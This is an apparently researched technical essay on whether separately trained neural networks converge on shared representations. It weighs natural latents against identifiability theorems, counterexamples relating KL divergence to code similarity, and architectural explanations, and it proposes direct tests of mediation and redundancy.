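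This argument never uses mediation or redundancy. The event is an exact natural latent between a picture and its caption, but a trivial one, because the picture and caption are recodings of each other. The networks instead train on pairs of neighbouring events, which may have no natural latent. For example, suppose the events are runs of coin flips, and two runs are neighbours if they come from the same coin. Neighbouring runs then have no exact natural latent, but the networks still end up with the same dot products. So this kind of convergence is evidence that both networks learned the same statistics, whether or not those statistics contain a natural latent.

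Real captions don't correspond one-to-one with pictures, and Huh and colleagues accept that their mathematical argument doesn't hold in that case. They suggest that the information the inputs share would limit the agreement. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects to the proposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events, because it is not a representation and so representations could not converge to it. Natural latents, where they exist, would answer this objection because they are definite variables. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) instead states the hypothesis as a generative model, with one hidden space and a separate generator for each modality. It notes that most methods for aligning networks then assume that learning inverts the generators, which is what the identifiability theorems are meant to prove.

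### Two models with the same predictions

An older theorem explains agreement between networks without assuming any hidden variables. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider every model of the form

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

In a language model, $x$ is the text so far, $y$ is the next token (a word or part of a word), and $f(x)$ is the vector in the last layer. Image classifiers, the language models BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3, and contrastive predictive coding (the method that introduced InfoNCE) all have this form.

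Take two tokens $y_A$ and $y_B$. The sum in the denominator cancels from the ratio of their probabilities, which leaves

$$\big(g(y_A)-g(y_B)\big)\cdot f(x)=\log\frac{p(y_A\mid x)}{p(y_B\mid x)}.$$

If a second model $(f',g')$ makes exactly the same predictions, the right-hand side is the same for both. Suppose the code has $M$ dimensions and $M$ pairs of tokens give linearly independent differences in both models. Let $L$ and $L'$ be the matrices with these differences as columns. Then $L^\top f(x)=L'^\top f'(x)$, so one code is an invertible linear map of the other. Roeder and colleagues call the condition on the differences diversity, and it requires at least $M+1$ possible outputs. In their 2020 experiments, codes came closer to being linear maps of each other as the data, the network and the amount of training grew.

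These codes are not natural latents of the text so far and the next token, because they satisfy mediation but not redundancy. Within the model, the prediction depends on the text only through $f(x)$, so the code mediates. But the next token comes nowhere near determining the code. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, so any variable that the next token determines has at most 15.6 bits of entropy, while the code differs between practically any two texts. Two language models can therefore agree up to a linear map on a variable that badly violates redundancy.

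This doesn't contradict Wentworth and Lorell's result that only a natural latent guarantees translation, because their result allows Bob to use any mediator, including the raw text. Roeder and colleagues restrict both models to dot products of a fixed dimension, which makes translation possible. This restriction also makes linear agreement between real language models hard to count as evidence for natural latents, since the models' shared form and predictions are enough to explain it.

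### From agreement to the true latents

Two models can agree with each other and both misrepresent the world. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, therefore add assumptions about how the data arise. Each class $c$, such as "hare", has a vector $v_c$ on a sphere. The latents $z$ of an image of that class cluster around it,

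$$p(z\mid c)\propto e^{\kappa\,v_c\cdot z},$$

and an injective function turns $z$ into the image. They begin with a training method that gives every image its own label and trains the network to name the image from an augmented copy. If the class vectors are numerous and spread out enough, any network that minimises this loss recovers $z$ up to a linear map. The final layer assigns the same weight vector to all images of one class, although training never provides the classes.

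The theorem extends to ordinary classification, the special case in which the labels are the classes themselves. The proof resembles Zimmermann and colleagues' proof for InfoNCE, except that images cluster around class vectors rather than around each other. In 2024 tests on standard benchmarks, networks trained on simple classification tasks recovered the known latents up to a linear map.

In this model, the class mediates exactly between two images of the same class. An image doesn't fully determine its class, because the clusters overlap, but the error can be small. With two classes at opposite poles of an ordinary sphere and $\kappa=5$, an image leaves about 0.03 bits of uncertainty on average about its class. (The theorem needs more than two classes.) When the error is this small, the class is very nearly a natural latent, and the final layer's weights represent it. The code $f(x)$ also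 contains the class, along with all the image's other latents, which a second image of the same class doesn't share.

In their 2025 position paper, Reizinger and colleagues use this result to explain the convergence that Huh and colleagues observed. Many training objectives are forms of the same cross-entropy loss. If networks trained with different objectives all recover the true latents up to a linear map, they must also match each other up to a linear map. Unlike Roeder and colleagues' explanation, this one also applies to networks that solve different prediction tasks.

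Identifiability theory leaves much unexplained about when separately trained networks have similar codes. Contrastive and non-contrastive networks trained on ImageNet often do, but almost no identifiability theorem covers the non-contrastive ones, except for the method with one label per image. Vision transformers, which are widely used, tend to have less similar codes. The theorems also don't account for a network's initialization or how it learns, and Reizinger and colleagues cite evidence that small differences near the optimum of the loss can produce qualitatively different models. They conclude that the Platonic hypothesis can be true only for some set of models, and that nobody can yet specify which.

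*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes a similar point about a much simpler system, the linear autoencoder, which compresses data with one matrix and reconstructs them with another. The training procedure determines whether distances in the code agree across runs.

### Nearly equal predictions and dissimilar codes

Roeder and colleagues assume that two models make exactly the same predictions, which never happens in practice. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a small KL divergence between two models' predictions does not guarantee that their codes nearly match.

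The construction uses two dimensions and four labels. In the first model, the vectors $g(y)$ for car, truck, ship and horse are equally spaced around a circle of radius $\rho$, in that order, and the code of each image points close to the vector of its label. The second model is the same except that truck and ship trade places, along with the codes of their images. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other, because linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite, and car and ship are opposite in the first model but adjacent in the second.

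Both models still choose the right label for every image, but they differ in which wrong label they rank second. As $\rho$ grows, the total probability of the wrong labels approaches zero, so the KL divergence does too, while the codes do not change. Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair and measured the codes' similarity by mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for codes that match up to a linear map.

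| Length $\rho$ of the label vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

Something like this also occurs in training. The same image classifier was trained twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with two-dimensional codes. The trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in the other. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This supports the theorem less than it seems to, because the KL divergence between the two models was about 1.1, which is not small. Also, ten classes on a plane leave each class with only two neighbours, while a network with hundreds of dimensions has far more room to place related classes together.

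Nielsen and colleagues then looked for a distance between predictions that does control the codes. The log-likelihood variance distance treats the probabilities of unlikely labels as seriously as those of likely ones. For a label $y$, one of its main terms is

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\left[\frac{\log p(y\mid x)}{\psi_p(y)}-\frac{\log p'(y\mid x)}{\psi_{p'}(y)}\right]},$$

where $\psi_p(y)$ is the standard deviation, over inputs, of $\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)$ for a fixed reference label $y_0$. A companion term compares the models across labels for a fixed input, and the distance is the largest of these and a few related terms. Under diversity and some technical conditions, models within a distance $\varepsilon$ have codes whose dissimilarity, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most $2M\varepsilon$. In the simulation above this distance stayed at about 1.32 while the KL divergence vanished.

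The bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for two dimensions and 0.0005 for a thousand. The two CIFAR-10 classifiers were about 1.55 apart, so the bound gives no guarantee for them. On a simple synthetic task, though, networks of width 256 had predictions closer to each other and more similar codes than networks of width 16, so larger networks may learn more similar codes in practice, as Huh and colleagues predicted.

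Natural latents still give a guarantee in this example. If each image has exactly one correct label, the label is an exact natural latent between the image and the label. A classifier whose loss is 0.01 bits has a code that leaves at most 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the label, however the classes are arranged. Both models in the construction therefore determine the natural latent almost perfectly, even though their codes are unrelated by a linear measure of similarity. The guarantee weakens gradually as the loss rises, but it covers only the label, which is much less than the linear theorem covers.

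### Other reasons for networks to agree

Koepke and colleagues say that agreement on broad categories is expected from overlapping internet data. Vision and language models learn from pictures and texts that people chose to publish, often on the same pages and about the same things. This explanation doesn't exclude natural latents. A natural latent is a property of a distribution, so two networks that learn from the same distribution should find the same one. But they would also agree on much else, including details specific to the collection. Agreement between networks trained on very different data would be better evidence, particularly if they agreed on the variables that persist across collections and disagreed on the rest.

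Architecture can produce agreement even before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between models with random weights. Width inflates CKA, but an untrained model is as wide as its trained counterpart, so that bias probably doesn't explain the gap. The paper concludes that training makes the models less alike, and that the remaining agreement comes from their architecture and the statistics of language. The comparison doesn't establish the second claim, because trained networks can resemble each other for different reasons than random ones do. But it does show that a high CKA alone isn't evidence of learning. The agreement was also strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed, which counts somewhat against the idea that networks converge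 because they are becoming more accurate.

Engineers' choices also lead networks to share latents, since vision networks trained on the same augmentations will tend to keep the same content. Huh and colleagues raise the broader worry that networks could grow alike even if quite different kinds of intelligence are possible, because researchers often design systems to mimic human reasoning and the available hardware favours some designs over others.

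*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlation-based measures can't distinguish a genuine representation from a spurious match, and calls for tests of how the rest of the network uses a code. Shuffled baselines answer part of this objection by ruling out matches that arise by chance. They can't rule out matches that come from a real but irrelevant regularity, as when both networks tend to register the length of a caption or the clutter in its picture.

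### Direct tests of mediation and redundancy

None of these studies measures whether a network's latents satisfy the two conditions for a natural latent, mediation and redundancy. A literature search in October 2026 found no other study that reports mediation or redundancy errors for a trained network. The closest evidence comes from studies of synthetic and rendered scenes, where researchers know the true latents and can check what the code contains. These studies report the share of variance explained, which shows whether the code holds the content but not how much dependence between the views it leaves unexplained.

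Redundancy should be the easier condition to test. Suppose a researcher takes a discrete feature $\Lambda$ from a vision network, such as which of 50 groups a code falls into, and trains a second network to predict it from one patch $X_1$ of the photograph. The predictor's average loss is an upper bound on $H(\Lambda\mid X_1)$, whatever its architecture. A loss of 0.2 bits for each of two distant patches would therefore show that the feature is redundant to within 0.2 bits, apart from sampling error.

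Mediation is harder to test, because one must show that nothing else connects the patches. A researcher could train one network to predict the second patch from $\Lambda$ alone and another to predict it from $\Lambda$ and the first patch. If the second network does much better, $\Lambda$ probably fails to mediate. If it does no better, $\Lambda$ may mediate, or the network may have been too weak to use the extra information.

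Simulated scenes avoid this difficulty because their designer can calculate how much the views share. They would also let researchers test natural latents against the other explanations. Researchers could train some pairs of networks with different architectures on views that have a natural latent, and other pairs on views that don't, such as short runs of flips from the same coin. If both kinds of pair converged equally well, convergence would be no evidence for natural latents. If networks that differed both in architecture and in how much style their codes could hold shared only the natural latent, that would be much stronger evidence than any similarity score between existing models.
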